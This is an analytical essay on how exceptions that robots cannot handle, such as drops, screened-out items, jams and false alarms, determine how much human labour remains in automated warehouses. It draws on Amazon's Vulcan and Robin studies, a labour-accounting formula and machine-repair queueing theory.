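# Why rare exceptions set the pace of automation in warehouses and logistics

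## How a fulfilment centre works, and the claim about exceptions

A fulfilment centre is a warehouse that stores goods for online shops and sends them to individual customers. Goods arrive in pallets and cartons and leave in parcels that often hold a single item, so people or machines have to handle nearly every item separately, several times. For most of the industry's history, people did this work on foot. Since 2012, robots have taken over a growing share of it, first the carrying and later some of the sorting and grasping, but the largest centres still employ thousands of people.

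One explanation for why people still work there is that robots handle ordinary cases well and unusual ones badly, such as a torn bag, a book wedged behind a box, or a machine that stalls in the middle of an aisle. A case is an exception if it leaves the automated process and takes up a person's time. On this view, how fast warehouse jobs disappear depends more on the exceptions than on the ordinary work. Judging this claim requires some knowledge of how a fulfilment centre works. Amazon is the best example because it runs over a million robots and its engineers have published papers about several of them.

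### One item's path through the building

*Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026), published in the trade publication Supply Chain Dive, follows goods through Amazon's fulfilment centre in Kent, near Seattle. The building opened in 2016, has about 3,500 employees and can handle more than a million items a day. Suppose one of those items is a bottle of shampoo.

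The item arrives by truck, and staff unload its carton onto a conveyor belt by hand. A 2025 GeekWire list of Amazon's machines describes trailer unloading as a possible future role for Digit, a two-legged robot that Amazon was then testing.

Next comes stowing, which means putting incoming goods into storage. A plastic bin, or tote, brings the bottle to a work station, and a robot brings a pod, a mobile fabric shelf with many small compartments. A worker finds a gap and puts the bottle in. Amazon spreads its stock of any one product over many pods, so that software has a choice of where to fetch it from later. (At a few other sites an arm with a sense of touch, Vulcan, does some of the stowing.)

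When a customer orders the shampoo, picking begins. The software chooses a specific bottle on a specific pod, and a squat Hercules drive robot carries that pod to a picking station. A projector lights up the right part of the pod, and the worker takes out the bottle and drops it into another tote.

Orders for one item and orders for several then follow separate automated routes to packing. Some goods go through a machine that measures them and applies just enough wrapping. The items in a larger order have to come together first. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers Enables Humans and Robots* (Allgor, Cezik and Chen, 2023) describes a wall of shelves where each unfinished order occupies one shelf until its last item arrives. People then pack the items together, while software suggests the box size and a dispenser feeds out the tape.

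At Kent, employees take the finished parcels to the dock. In newer buildings, robots do this. According to Amazon, its centre in Shreveport, Louisiana, which opened in October 2024, has an arm named Robin that lifts parcels off a conveyor and sets them on small drive robots. A second arm, Cardinal, pulls single parcels out of a pile, reads their labels and places them in the right cart, and a wheeled robot, Proteus, takes the cart to the loading dock. People then load the truck, at least in the sister building that Fortune (2024) visited in Mt. Juliet, Tennessee.

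At Shreveport, only a few steps still need people, including unpacking arriving goods and putting them into bins, according to the press article *The Robots Fueling Amazon’s Automation*. A robotic arm called Sparrow then finds the wanted item in one bin and moves it to another. Even so, BTW Media, a technology news site, puts the building's workforce at 2,500 once it runs at full scale.

### What the drive robots took over, and what they left

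The drives, robots that carry shelves to workers, came first. Until 2012 Amazon's workers walked the aisles and fetched products from tall shelves, sometimes with a printout to guide them, as BloombergQuint recounts. Pickers and stowers spent much of their time walking between shelves. That year Amazon bought Kiva Systems, the Massachusetts company that made the robots, for about $775 million. The first Amazon centre to use them was running by 2014.

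Kiva's design works because the robot never handles the goods. A drive slides under a pod, lifts it, carries it across a fenced floor by reading markers on the ground, waits while a person picks or stows, and takes the pod back to a free spot. The job is the same whether the pod holds books or shampoo. Only people handle the individual items, whose variety makes grasping hard.

Later improvements kept that division of labour. Allgor and his colleagues at Amazon rewrote the software that decides which unit to fetch from which pod, but a person still handled each item picked. The old version filled its work list by deadline before looking for efficient trips. The new one cut the distance drives travel per picked item by 62%, so Amazon needed 31% fewer drives and saved half a billion dollars.

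Carrying is the oldest and most standardised automation in the building, but it also has exceptions that need people on call. Kent employs "Amnesty Floor Monitors", who restart stalled robots and clear obstructions from the robots' floor. BTW Media summarises a 2019 project by MIT and Amazon Robotics that catalogued fallen products, spills, failed drives and dirty floor markers. To reach a failed drive safely, staff may have to close off a much larger area, which blocks traffic and leaves pickers waiting.

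### The fleet and the workforce

In *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots, Which Is Bad News*, Wilkins (2026) compares Amazon's fleet of over a million robots in October 2026 with its more than 1.5 million full- and part-time workers.

Most of Amazon's million robots move and transport things, and only several thousand are arms that can grasp a product or a parcel, according to an interview with Scott Dresser, the head of Amazon's robotics business, relayed in 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Arms therefore make up less than one in a hundred of the machines. Amazon expects to more than double their number during 2026, which would still leave them a small minority. Announced arms also don't always stay in service. Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (2025) presented a system that coordinates several arms at once, but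 Amazon had stopped using it in its operations by February 2026.

The payroll figure is just as mixed. EcommerceBytes gives 1.578 million employees for the third quarter of 2025, excluding contractors and temporary staff. About 350,000 of Amazon's employees work in corporate jobs, according to Daily Sabah's *Amazon earnings beat estimates on surging cloud growth*. The other 1.2 million or so include people who work outside the warehouses, such as staff at Whole Foods grocery shops. The popular comparison of robots with workers therefore compares a fleet of mostly shelf-carriers with a workforce partly in offices and supermarkets, and it doesn't show how much work has moved from people to robots.

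Amazon's much-quoted statement that robots help with 75% of customer orders has the same weakness. An order counts towards that figure even if a robot only brought a pod to a person who then picked, checked and packed the items. BTW Media makes this point and suggests better measures, such as interventions per task and minutes of labour per correct order, few of which Amazon publishes.

### Tasks, jobs and routine work

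Economists distinguish tasks from jobs. A task is one piece of work, such as finding an item or taping a box, and a job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do. Before Kiva, a picker's job included walking to the shelf, finding the compartment, grasping the item and putting it in a container. The drives removed the walking, and the projector lights removed much of the searching. The job remained but had fewer tasks, and each picker handled more items.

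That can still eliminate jobs. If every picker handles twice as many items and the number of orders stays the same, the warehouse needs half as many pickers, even though no machine has fully replaced any one picker.

The standard account of which tasks machines take over comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them into a program. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive in non-routine ones that call for problem-solving or complex communication. Their examples of routine manual work include picking and sorting, while they class truck driving as non-routine.

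More than twenty years later, people at Kent still pick by hand. Picking covers very different cases. A worker can remove a box standing alone in a compartment by following a rule, but needs some improvisation to remove a soft bag trapped under two other products, and may meet both cases within a minute. The task is therefore partly routine and partly non-routine. The boundary between the two has also moved since 2003, because engineers no longer have to write all the rules themselves. Sparrow, for instance, relies on a foundation model, a large AI model with broad training, which reduces the need for separate rules for each product, according to 虎嗅网.

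However, much of the human work in Amazon's older buildings consists of whole tasks that machines do not yet do, rather than exceptions. The Kent picker takes a bottle of shampoo from a pod because no robot at that station can do it. Exceptions become the main source of human work in a task only once a machine does most of it, which is what Amazon is trying to achieve with its robotic arms.

### The argument in four premises

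For a task that has got that far, the case for exceptions as the pacemaker goes like this:

1. After a machine has taken over the common cases, some cases remain that it cannot finish.
2. Each of these takes more human time than a common case did.
3. People must stay within reach whenever the machine runs.
4. The remaining cases shrink more slowly than engineers automated the common ones.

Therefore jobs disappear at the pace at which exceptions shrink.

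A warehouse could refute the idea that some cases always remain by running one step for months, on its ordinary stock, without handing anything to a person. The count would have to include everything that enters the building, because a machine can look flawless if staff remove the awkward items first. Catalogue figures, such as Amazon's claim that its Sparrow arm can handle more than 200 million products, don't show how often a machine completes a move. The idea would also fail if a company redesigned the goods or the building until the hard cases stopped arising, as Kiva nearly did for carrying.

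A dead drive plausibly takes staff longer to handle than an ordinary item, because they first have to close off part of the floor. It is much less clear that an item takes them longer when a robot declines to pick it. If Vulcan finds no safe way to take a product out of a pod, the request goes to a manual station, where a person may need no more time than for any other pick. Most of the extra work falls on the drives, which have to move the pod again. Timed records of people at work would settle whether exceptions take them longer. If people clear exceptions as quickly as they once handled ordinary items, a machine that finishes 95 cases in 100 removes about 95% of the handling time, and the remaining cases matter far less than they must for the argument to hold.

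Whether people must be present the whole time depends on whether exceptions can wait, and in Amazon's system they can't wait long. Every shipment has a picking deadline. A half-picked order also occupies its shelf on the wall, and when the shelves run out, the wall jams and holds up the pickers behind it, a condition that Allgor and colleagues call gridlock. The premise that people must be present would be false if centres ran whole shifts with nobody inside and left their exceptions for the morning. It would be weaker if a few people in a distant office could resolve exceptions for many buildings over a network, since each building would then need only a little of someone's time.

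The conclusion about pace depends mostly on the claim that exceptions shrink slowly, which can't be tested until it has a unit. Suppose a machine goes from handling no cases to 90% of them in five years, and from 90% to 99% in the next five. Measured in percentage points, progress has slowed tenfold, but a slowdown was almost unavoidable with only ten points left to gain. Measured by the proportional fall in the share of cases left to people, progress hasn't slowed, because that share fell by 90% in each period. Only the proportional version is a substantial claim about robots. It would be refuted if measurements over several years, on a constant mix of goods, showed the share of exceptions falling each year by at least the same proportion as when the common cases were being automated. The mix has to be constant because operators may give an improving machine harder items, which can keep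 the share of exceptions level even as the machine gets better.

The four premises are not enough to establish the conclusion, because they concern human time per item, and the number of jobs also depends on the number of items. According to EcommerceBytes, Amazon's customers bought 11% more units in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, while the company's headcount rose by less than 2%. If a warehouse's exceptions per thousand items fall by 10% a year while its orders grow by 10%, it needs almost as many people to deal with exceptions as before. Robots there don't displace current workers, but the warehouse hires fewer new ones than it otherwise would.

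## What counts as an exception

A case is one unit of work, such as an item to store or a parcel to sort. It counts as an exception only if it leaves the automated path and takes up a person's time, because the claim about jobs is about human time. Such a case counts whether the machine tried and failed or never tried.

People often use "exception" to mean other things. A failed attempt is a single try that didn't work, and nobody has to step in if the machine tries again and succeeds. An error is a wrong result, such as a product in the wrong compartment, and it takes no human time until somebody finds it. An unfamiliar item is one the machine has not handled before. Ordinary variation is the spread of sizes, weights and positions that engineers built the machine to handle. Any of these can lead to an exception, but they often don't, and some exceptions involve none of them.

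Warehouse robots have to handle unfamiliar products routinely, so a product does not count as an exception just because it is new to the robot. *ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains records of more than 235,000 picks by a robot arm in an Amazon warehouse, covering more than 190,000 different products. In these records, the arm picked most products only once or twice. An arm that needed help with every unfamiliar product would have been useless there.

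The most detailed public figures on where exceptions come from concern Vulcan, Amazon's touch-sensitive stowing arm. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues built it at Amazon Robotics, and in *Stow* (2025) they describe the machine and count its failures. They were reporting on their own product, but they are frank about what went wrong.

### How the stowing robot works

Amazon's staff stow more than 14 billion items a year by hand. The compartments of a pod are crowded, and elastic bands across the front of each one keep items from falling out while a drive carries the pod, but they also obstruct a robot's cameras and gripper. A single warehouse may stock over a million different products, and new ones arrive all the time. Hudson and colleagues wanted a system that could stow 80% of a warehouse's items at 300 an hour, for more than 20 hours a day.

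Goods arrive mixed together in totes, and a worker first takes them out one at a time. The worker checks for damage, open boxes and expired items, and holds back anything the robot isn't allowed to handle, such as liquids. The worker then lays everything else flat on a conveyor. One worker feeds three robot cells.

Each cell holds up to 32 waiting items in a wall of slots. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it through the bands. AI models then estimate how much room each compartment has, and how much it would have if the robot pushed the contents together. The software compares the waiting items with up to 52 compartments and chooses which item to stow, where to put it and how to get it in.

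A small arm turns the chosen item to the right angle by pressing a rotating foam disc onto it. The main gripper holds the item between two paddles with built-in conveyor belts, while a separate arm hooks the elastic bands out of the way. If the compartment already has a gap, the belts feed the item straight in. If it doesn't, the robot slides a thin aluminium plank into the compartment and sweeps the contents to one side. Force sensors measure how much space this makes. If the space is too small, the robot returns the item to the wall of slots to wait for another compartment.

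The robot puts about eight items into one side of a pod before the next pod comes. Changing pods takes around six seconds, so the software can save time by attempting tight fits before it switches pods.

### What happened in 100,000 attempts

The system made more than 500,000 stows in a large fulfilment centre, and human observers checked the outcome of the most recent 100,000 attempts. In 85.86% of them, the item went into the compartment correctly and nothing fell or broke. In another 9.31%, classed as unproductive, the item didn't go in but stayed safely in the gripper and could go back for another try.

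The remaining 4.83% were defective. In 3.77% of attempts, the item in the gripper or one already in the pod fell on the floor. Amazon calls fallen goods "amnesty", hence the Amnesty Floor Monitors at Kent. The robot damaged something in 0.24% of attempts. A further 0.82% had some other fault, such as an item sticking out of the compartment or a band that hadn't closed.

| Method | Attempts | Successful | Unproductive | Defective |
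|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting into free space | about 79,800 | 90.72% | 5.68% | 3.60% |
| Pushing items aside first | about 20,200 | 66.67% | 23.66% | 9.68% |
| All attempts | 100,000 | 85.86% | 9.31% | 4.83% |

Hudson and colleagues classify these outcomes in much the same way as the definition of an exception. They write that unproductive attempts only waste time, whereas people have to fix drops and damage. So about 14% of attempts failed, but only 4% to 5% produced an exception. The exception rate is uncertain because some of the "other" faults may never have taken up anyone's time, although the observers thought somebody ought to correct them and an overhanging item may fall out later when the pod moves.

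These are shares of attempts, and an item can have several. If retries went as well as first attempts and the robot kept trying, about 95 of every 100 items on the conveyor would be stowed properly and about 5 would end in a defect. In practice retries probably go worse, because an item that the robot has already failed to stow is more likely to be hard to stow. The system can also send an item out for a person to stow, but the published counts don't show how often that happens.

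Crowded compartments cause a disproportionate share of the problems. Pushing items aside accounted for a fifth of the attempts but half of the unproductive ones and 40% of the defects. Often the robot couldn't get the plank between the wall and the nearest item. In other cases the contents were too heavy to move, or they jammed. In one example, the ridges of a half-hidden plastic package caught on its neighbours as the plank squeezed them together. A product that is routine in a half-empty compartment can therefore be an exception in a full one. Leaving more space in the pods would presumably reduce exceptions, but Amazon packs the pods tightly to keep more goods close to its customers.

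### Why items fell or broke

The elastic bands were the most common cause of drops. In 4.8% of stows, the band arm missed a band or a band still overlapped the opening. An item can then catch on the band, which sometimes flings it back out. This caused 19% of all drops. These figures imply that about one in seven of these stows ended in a drop, compared with one in 27 overall.

The robot went ahead even when it had detected the overlap. By then it had already spent most of the cycle fetching the item, the last step took only one to four more seconds, and 60% of such stows still succeeded. The gamble is sensible if only the robot's time matters, but much worse if a person has to come and pick up the item. Hudson and colleagues accept that they need to change this behaviour before the system grows.

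Many of the other drops began like an unproductive attempt, with too little space in the compartment, but the robot didn't detect the problem. This usually happens with thin and soft items because they transmit little force to the sensors. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the compartment, bent downwards and slid to the floor. A rigid box in the same position would probably have pushed back, and the robot would have withdrawn it and tried elsewhere. Better detection can therefore turn exceptions into retries, even if the robot gets no better at stowing.

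Damage was rare, but Hudson and colleagues consider it so costly that the system would be commercially viable only if damage happened very occasionally. Over a quarter of the damage came from falls. Another 14% involved books, whose pages folded back when they hit the object next to them. In 10% of damage cases, the gripper crushed light boxes because it squeezed everything with the same force, and in 6% the plank harmed items. Gripping light items more gently should be easy. Damage to books is harder to prevent because it depends on slight overlaps between two objects, even though books are among the most familiar products in an Amazon warehouse.

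### How fast it worked

Hudson and colleagues report that in March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. The trade-press article *Enter*, from Inbound Logistics, reports that the robot is slightly faster than the average person, but Hudson and colleagues' figures are the better guide because they cover a stated period and compare robots and people working with the same goods and equally full pods.

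People's speed varied more. They were quick with small items and slow with large ones, and they lost time crouching for the bottom compartments or climbing a step ladder to the top ones. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, the people would stow 4.5% faster overall. Amazon has used Vulcan mainly on the top rows at Spokane and Hamburg, and expects to use it more widely in 2027.

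The March figures came from a simple rule that ranked each method by how often it had worked before. Hudson and colleagues also trained a model to predict how likely a stow was to succeed, and how long it would take, for a particular item, compartment and method. They tested it in one cell, assigning 922 pods at random to the rule or the model. The model raised the rate from 308 to 326 items an hour. They describe this as a gain of about 7%, although the two averages are 6% apart.

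The test measured speed, so it doesn't show whether the model also reduced drops. If the same share of attempts end in a drop, a faster robot drops more items per hour. Oddly, the old rule reached 308 items an hour in this test but only 224 over the month, and Hudson and colleagues don't explain why. The monthly average may include stoppages that a count by pod leaves out. That would matter because a person often has to clear a jam or restart a machine, and the outcomes of the 100,000 attempts have no category for either.

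Amazon's later research on stowing has a similar gap. *Visual Foresight for Robotic Stow* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a compartment will look after a stow, using pictures from before and after real stows. The model is scored on how closely its predicted item outlines match the real ones. The score doesn't measure whether better predictions prevent drops, although they might well do so.

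### Hard cases for the definition

Exceptions can arise at several points. A person may screen an item out before it reaches the machine, or the machine may assess the item and pass it to a person without attempting it. The machine may drop or damage the item, or pick up two at once. A check may require a person to look, and sometimes the machine stops. Not every use of human time counts as an exception, and a few cases are harder to classify than they look.

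A retry is not an exception, because nobody has to step in. An unproductive stow takes the robot 18 to 20 seconds, compared with 11 to 14 for a successful one. Enough retries could slow the robots so much that managers bring in people to help them catch up, but only the items those people stow would then be exceptions.

An item that the worker turns away at the entrance is an exception, even though no robot has failed. The bottle of shampoo that went through the Kent warehouse would be one, because the stowing robot isn't allowed to handle liquids. A person still has to stow it by hand, and it isn't counted in the 100,000 attempts.

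The items the worker held back could outnumber all the exceptions the observers counted. Hudson and colleagues don't report what share was held back, but they designed the system for 80% of items. If the worker turns away the other 20%, then of every 100 arriving items, 20 are held back and about four of the 80 that go in end in a defect. Screening would then produce five times as many exceptions as dropping and damaging items, and a robot that never dropped anything would still leave most of the exceptions.

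The worker at the entrance also spends time on the items that go in. That time counts as upkeep, which is the monitoring, checking and repair spread over all cases, and not as exception handling, because those items stay on the automated path. Upkeep is counted separately in the human work that remains.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement in a factory, where a soldering robot needs no continuous attention but an operator comes every 12 to 15 minutes to load and remove material. These visits are planned and don't mean that anything has gone wrong. Between them, the operator has time to test finished parts.

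A jam is harder to classify because the person who clears it is both rescuing an item and repairing a machine. The practical answer is to count that time once, as an exception, when someone has to free a stuck item. Scheduled servicing counts as upkeep.

A pick can succeed and still be an exception if the item later takes up a person's time. In the cell that Mitash and colleagues studied, scanners read each item's barcode as the arm moved it. When a scan failed, a person scanned the item by hand after it had left the cell.

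False alarms also count as exceptions. Mitash and colleagues trained image software to spot two defects, packaging that had come open and picks that lifted several objects at once. They call such defects "rare, but costly", and missing one costs more than a false alarm. Their basic detector caught 57% of the defects and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound picks.

If one pick in a hundred is defective, 10,000 picks would produce 57 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Mitash and colleagues think a warehouse needs a detector that catches over 95% of defects and flags under 1% of sound picks. Even at those limits, about half of the alarms would be false. If a person has to look at every flagged item, many exceptions will be sound items.

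An undetected error takes up human time later. If the arm lifts two objects and nobody notices, the warehouse's records no longer match its stock. Someone may have to correct the mismatch days later, perhaps at another station or after a customer complains. The case becomes an exception at that point, but it already counts as a success in the robot's success rate.

### Why a drop costs more than a missed grasp

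Amazon's picking robots, which use suction cups, have problems that closely resemble the stowing robot's drops and retries. The largest studies are of Robin, which loads parcels onto drive robots. By 2023, the Robin fleet was handling up to 6 million packages a day (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023, *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation*).

The robot Robin uses eight suction cups to pick packages from a pile of boxes, bags and envelopes. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, distinguish several ways it can fail: it may find no pick it can reach without a collision, grasp a package and then lose it, or pick up more than one. They compared different ways of choosing the next pick across the fleet, testing each on over a million picks. The best hand-written rule succeeded 92.28% of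 the time. A model trained on earlier picks succeeded 93.73% of the time, which cut failures by about a fifth.

It's hard to say how much human work that saved, because a failure here means only that the package didn't get from the conveyor to the drive. Li and colleagues found that a sizeable portion of failures involved faulty hardware, such as worn suction cups, which better ranking of picks can't fix.

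A later study is more helpful because it explains what happens to a package after a missed pick. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) trained a model to adjust the position and angle of each pick before the arm moved. They ran a million picks under each condition, in test cells that resembled Robin's, and missed picks fell from 2.23% without the model to 1.80% with it.

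Sometimes the missed package stays on the belt or falls back onto it, and the arm can try again. This only reduces throughput. If the package falls outside the belt, a person has to deal with it, and it may block the cell until then. It may also be lost or damaged. Only packages that fall outside the belt count as exceptions, and Li and colleagues don't report what share of missed picks they make up.

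The same change made the arm slightly more likely to pick up several packages at once (0.89% of picks, up from 0.84%), perhaps because a firmer hold made it easier to lift a neighbouring package as well. Per million picks, the change meant roughly 4,300 fewer misses and 500 more multiple picks. This is worthwhile only if a multiple pick costs less than about nine times as much as an average miss. The study doesn't report these costs, so reducing missed picks by a fifth could save a lot of human time or fairly little.

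Picks with no reachable option stayed at about 4.5% with or without the model, more than twice the rate of misses. The published figures don't show how many of the packages with no reachable option went to a person.

Loose products are more varied than parcels and easier to damage. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that picks them out of totes. The items include plush toys, round bottles, transparent packaging and boxes that can come open. The paper ranks the consequences of failure in the same order as the parcel study. If the item stays in the tote undamaged, the arm can try again and little is lost. An item on the ground may need a person to remove it and may get in the way of other robots. Picking several items together causes further errors downstream, and somebody has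 to replace a damaged item.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on colour and depth images to predict which picks would succeed, and tested it on about 17,000 picks over a week. They estimate that, compared with the older method, it could reduce failed picks by 38% and drops by 41%, but cases where the arm lifts more than one item by only 2%. They don't publish the counts, and a trial of that size may have included few of the rarer failures. Still, the results suggest that an improvement can make some kinds of exception much less common while barely affecting others.

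### What the published success rates measure

Companies and researchers describe robots with similar-sounding figures that have different denominators. Amazon says Vulcan can pick and stow about 75% of the types of items in its fulfilment centres, and Barchart's *amazon robot can feel what it touches* applies that figure to the one million unique products in the Spokane warehouse. The 75% is a share of the catalogue, so a product that sells once a year counts as much as one that sells a thousand times a day. If the remaining quarter is mostly slow sellers, people may handle only a tenth of the individual items, but if it includes popular liquids such as shampoo and detergent, they may handle far more than a quarter.

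Hudson and colleagues' 86% is a share of attempts, and the robot only attempts items that a worker has already let through. The figure also counts both harmless retries and broken products as failures. It therefore understates how well the robot handles the items it tries and excludes the ones it never gets.

The exception rate for Vulcan's picking arm depends on whether it is measured per extraction or per request. In the first three months of 2025, the arm completed 4,690 of 5,157 extractions, a success rate of 90.9%, as 虎嗅网 reports. But about 19.4% of requests failed at the planning stage and went straight to people. Failed extractions also go to people. If each remaining request led to one extraction, the arm delivered about 73 of every 100 items requested, and roughly 27 in 100 requests were exceptions, compared with about 9 in 100 extractions.

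Other measures use time. *Habilis-β* (2026), which presents a model for controlling robots, defines the mean time between interventions as the length of a run divided by the number of times someone had to step in. A robot that needs help once in an hour-long run scores one hour, however many items it handled. One intervention an hour would mean an exception in fewer than one item in 200 at the stowing robot's rate of 224 items an hour, but one in 20 at a rate of 20 items an hour. *Habilis-β* therefore plots the time between interventions against completed tasks per hour.

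Even the two together can miss human work, because a robot may keep running while people tidy up after it. At the rates Hudson and colleagues report, each stowing cell would produce a defect about every five minutes. Most of these defects are dropped items, which don't necessarily stop the cell, so the robot could run for an hour without help while about ten items collect on the floor.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines an intervention rate as the share of time steps in which the robot has stopped or is requesting help, and reports it beside the share of tasks that end in success. Both figures are needed because a task that a person rescued may still count as a success, so engineers can raise the success rate by making the robot request help sooner. Changing the threshold for requesting help also changes how many cases reach a person, even if the robot's skill stays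 the same.

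## How much human work exceptions leave

The number of jobs in a warehouse depends on hours of work, which can't be worked out from the number of exceptions alone. If people handle 5% of items, the warehouse may still need far more than 5% of its old labour, depending on how long each exception takes and how much time people spend looking after the machines during normal operation.

### From cases to hours

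Suppose a person used to spend an average of t seconds on each case. After automation, a share q of the cases still goes to a person, and each takes k times the old average, or kt seconds. Averaged over all cases, that is qkt seconds. People also feed, monitor, check and repair the machines, which adds upkeep of rt seconds per case. Adding the two and dividing by t gives the human work that remains, as a share of the old amount:

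H = qk + r

Suppose people used to spend 20 seconds on each of 1,000 items, or 20,000 seconds in total, and a machine now handles 95% of them. The other 50 items take people four times as long as before, or 4,000 seconds, and machine upkeep adds two seconds per item across all 1,000, or 2,000 seconds. People still do 6,000 seconds of work, which is 30% of the old total, even though only 5% of the items are exceptions.

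| Exception share (q) | Handling-time ratio (k) | Upkeep (r) | Remaining human work (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 1% | 4 | 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 3 | 10% | 70% |
| 20% | 4 | 25% | 105% |

Reducing the time each exception takes to resolve saves the same amount of work as reducing the number of exceptions by the same proportion. Neither can reduce H below r. In this example, once only 1% of cases are exceptions, upkeep accounts for most of the remaining work, so handling exceptions better would save little more.

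Upkeep can be large even in a well-designed system. At Amazon, one worker lays out items for three stowing robots, each about 92% as fast as a person. If this fills the worker's time, and people who stow by hand unpack their own totes, laying out items takes about 36% as much human time per item as manual stowing. If people also stow a fifth of all items by hand at the usual speed because the robots can't accept them, about half of the original human work remains, not counting time spent picking up dropped items.

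*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) gives a fuller version of this accounting. It covers the reviews that large companies carry out before they buy or build software, but the arithmetic applies to any process. Canale divides upkeep into routine checks of cases the machine completed, correction of its mistakes, and support that continues however many cases arrive. Canale also counts work that moves to other departments or suppliers, so H doesn't shrink when a warehouse sends its repairs to a contractor, even though the warehouse's own payroll does.

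### Why hard cases hold more of the labour

Exceptions can take longer than the average case even if automation makes nobody slower. For example, 100 cases might take 1,000 minutes in total: 20 hard ones at 20 minutes each and 80 easier ones at seven and a half. If a machine takes over the easier ones, it automates 80% of the cases but only 60% of the work, leaving people with the other 400 minutes, or 40%.

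Exceptions may also take longer to handle after automation, because a person who takes over a case from a machine may have to work out what the machine has already done, or clear up after it. If that adds 50% to the time, the same 20 cases take up 60% of the old labour. The ratio k is therefore the product of how long the cases took before automation relative to the average (here, 2) and how much longer they take after it (here, 1.5 times), which gives 3.

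Canale proves more generally that the exceptions' share of the old labour equals their share of cases plus a term that measures how strongly the chance of becoming an exception rises with handling time. If slower cases are at least as likely as quick ones to go to a person, the exceptions' share of labour is at least as large as their share of cases.

That condition often fails in a warehouse, because the tasks that are hard for robots differ from those that are hard for people. A gripper's sensors may fail on a thin plastic bag that a person can stow in two seconds. Amazon's stowing robots have also worked mainly on the top rows of the pods, where people are slow. In such cases the robot takes over work that is slow for people and leaves them with quicker work, so k can fall below one. A company can check this in advance by timing its workers on the items the robot would decline, but it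 can measure the extra time caused by failed attempts only once the robot is in use.

### When automation adds work

People do more work than before whenever qk + r exceeds one. If an exception takes four times as much work as the old average case, and upkeep takes 10% of the old total, this happens once more than 22.5% of cases are exceptions. At those rates, a machine could complete three-quarters of all cases without help and still increase the labour bill.

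Canale illustrates the range with an invented organisation in which 140 full-time staff carry out reviews. Software takes over about 77% of the cases, but the remaining 23% accounted for 47% of the original labour. If people then resolve those exceptions in half the time and do little checking, the work needs about 44 staff. If exceptions take 50% longer than before and the software's work needs a lot of checking and correction, it needs 169. These figures rest on assumptions, but they show that the share of cases a machine handles is not enough to determine whether it saves labour.

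Low volume can have the same effect because some upkeep is fixed. In another of Canale's examples, a system needs 66 hours of support a month. Total human work rises by 45% with five cases a month but falls by 7% with 95 cases of the same kind, because the 66 hours are spread over more cases. Small warehouses face this problem with robots. Christina Gomez-Terry, who runs operations at Plus One Robotics, described some of the upkeep in a 2026 interview with Robotics & Automation News. Hoses tear after about half a million cycles, at places that laboratory tests don't predict, so the company has to keep spares ready. The graphics processors in its vision computers last four years or less.

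Routine help can also take more staff time than exceptions. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated two delivery robots using 33,079 recorded transport requests from a German hospital. Staff have to load and unload the robots, and clean them after some deliveries. The simulation assumes that every delivery requires about two minutes of coordination and has a 2% chance of a fault, which takes 12 minutes on average to fix. Faults therefore add only about a quarter of a minute per delivery, an eighth of the coordination time. A robot that never failed would still have needed most of this help. Deliveries by people alone had the lowest average lateness.

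### Why the hours don't give the number of staff

H measures work, but a warehouse has to employ whole people, and exceptions happen at unplanned times. If fifty robots each need help once an hour, for one minute, they keep one person busy for 50 minutes of that hour. This rate is plausible because Gomez-Terry treats an hour between interventions as the minimum engineers should design for.

That leaves ten free minutes, but the calls don't arrive at even intervals. Sometimes several robots stop within the same minute, and all but one have to wait. The free minutes come when no robot needs help, and they can't be saved for later. A second helper would shorten the queue but be idle most of the time.

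A small site might have ten more reliable robots, each of which needs help once in ten hours. Together they need one minute of help an hour. Someone still has to be nearby, because a stopped robot may block the others or hold up an order. If that person can do other work while waiting, the robots take up only one minute of each hour. If not, the site pays for 60 minutes of work and uses one. Assuming each robot does the work of one person, a dedicated attendant puts r at 10%, and further gains in reliability won't reduce it until the site can do without the attendant.

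Robots also tend to call for help when staff are busy, because that is when robots have work to do. In Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation, one rule assigned deliveries to minimise lateness, using a forecast of how much staff time each robot would need. Even so, 46% of robot deliveries under this rule began when none of the hospital's transporters was idle, compared with 18% when the software chose the robots' deliveries at random. A stricter rule, which used a robot only if idle workers could serve it, halved the calls to staff and reduced lateness, mostly by using the robots less. In another simulation, reported in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), two robots waited nearly two minutes on average for help, although the hospital's transporters had been busy less than half the time before the robots came.

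### The repairman problem

Operations researchers have studied this kind of queue for decades as the machine-repair or machine interference problem. A factory has a fixed number of machines that break down at random, and a smaller number of repairers. A machine that fails while all the repairers are busy waits. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008) describes the simplest version, in which a single repairer fixes machines in the order they failed.

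For the fifty robots, which run an average of 60 minutes between calls and need one minute per repair, this version gives an average wait of about 2.8 minutes. A one-minute problem therefore stops a robot for nearly four minutes, and about three of the fifty are stopped at any time. The helper works about 47 minutes in the hour, slightly less than 50, because a robot that is already waiting can't make another call.

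Crampes and Renault (2015), in *The Repairman Problem Revisited*, give a simple upper limit for any number of machines and repairers. Let m be the number of machines and s the number of repairers, let λ be the rate at which a running machine fails, and let μ be the rate at which a repairer fixes one. Then the average number of working machines is at most the smaller of

sμ/λ and mμ/(λ + μ).

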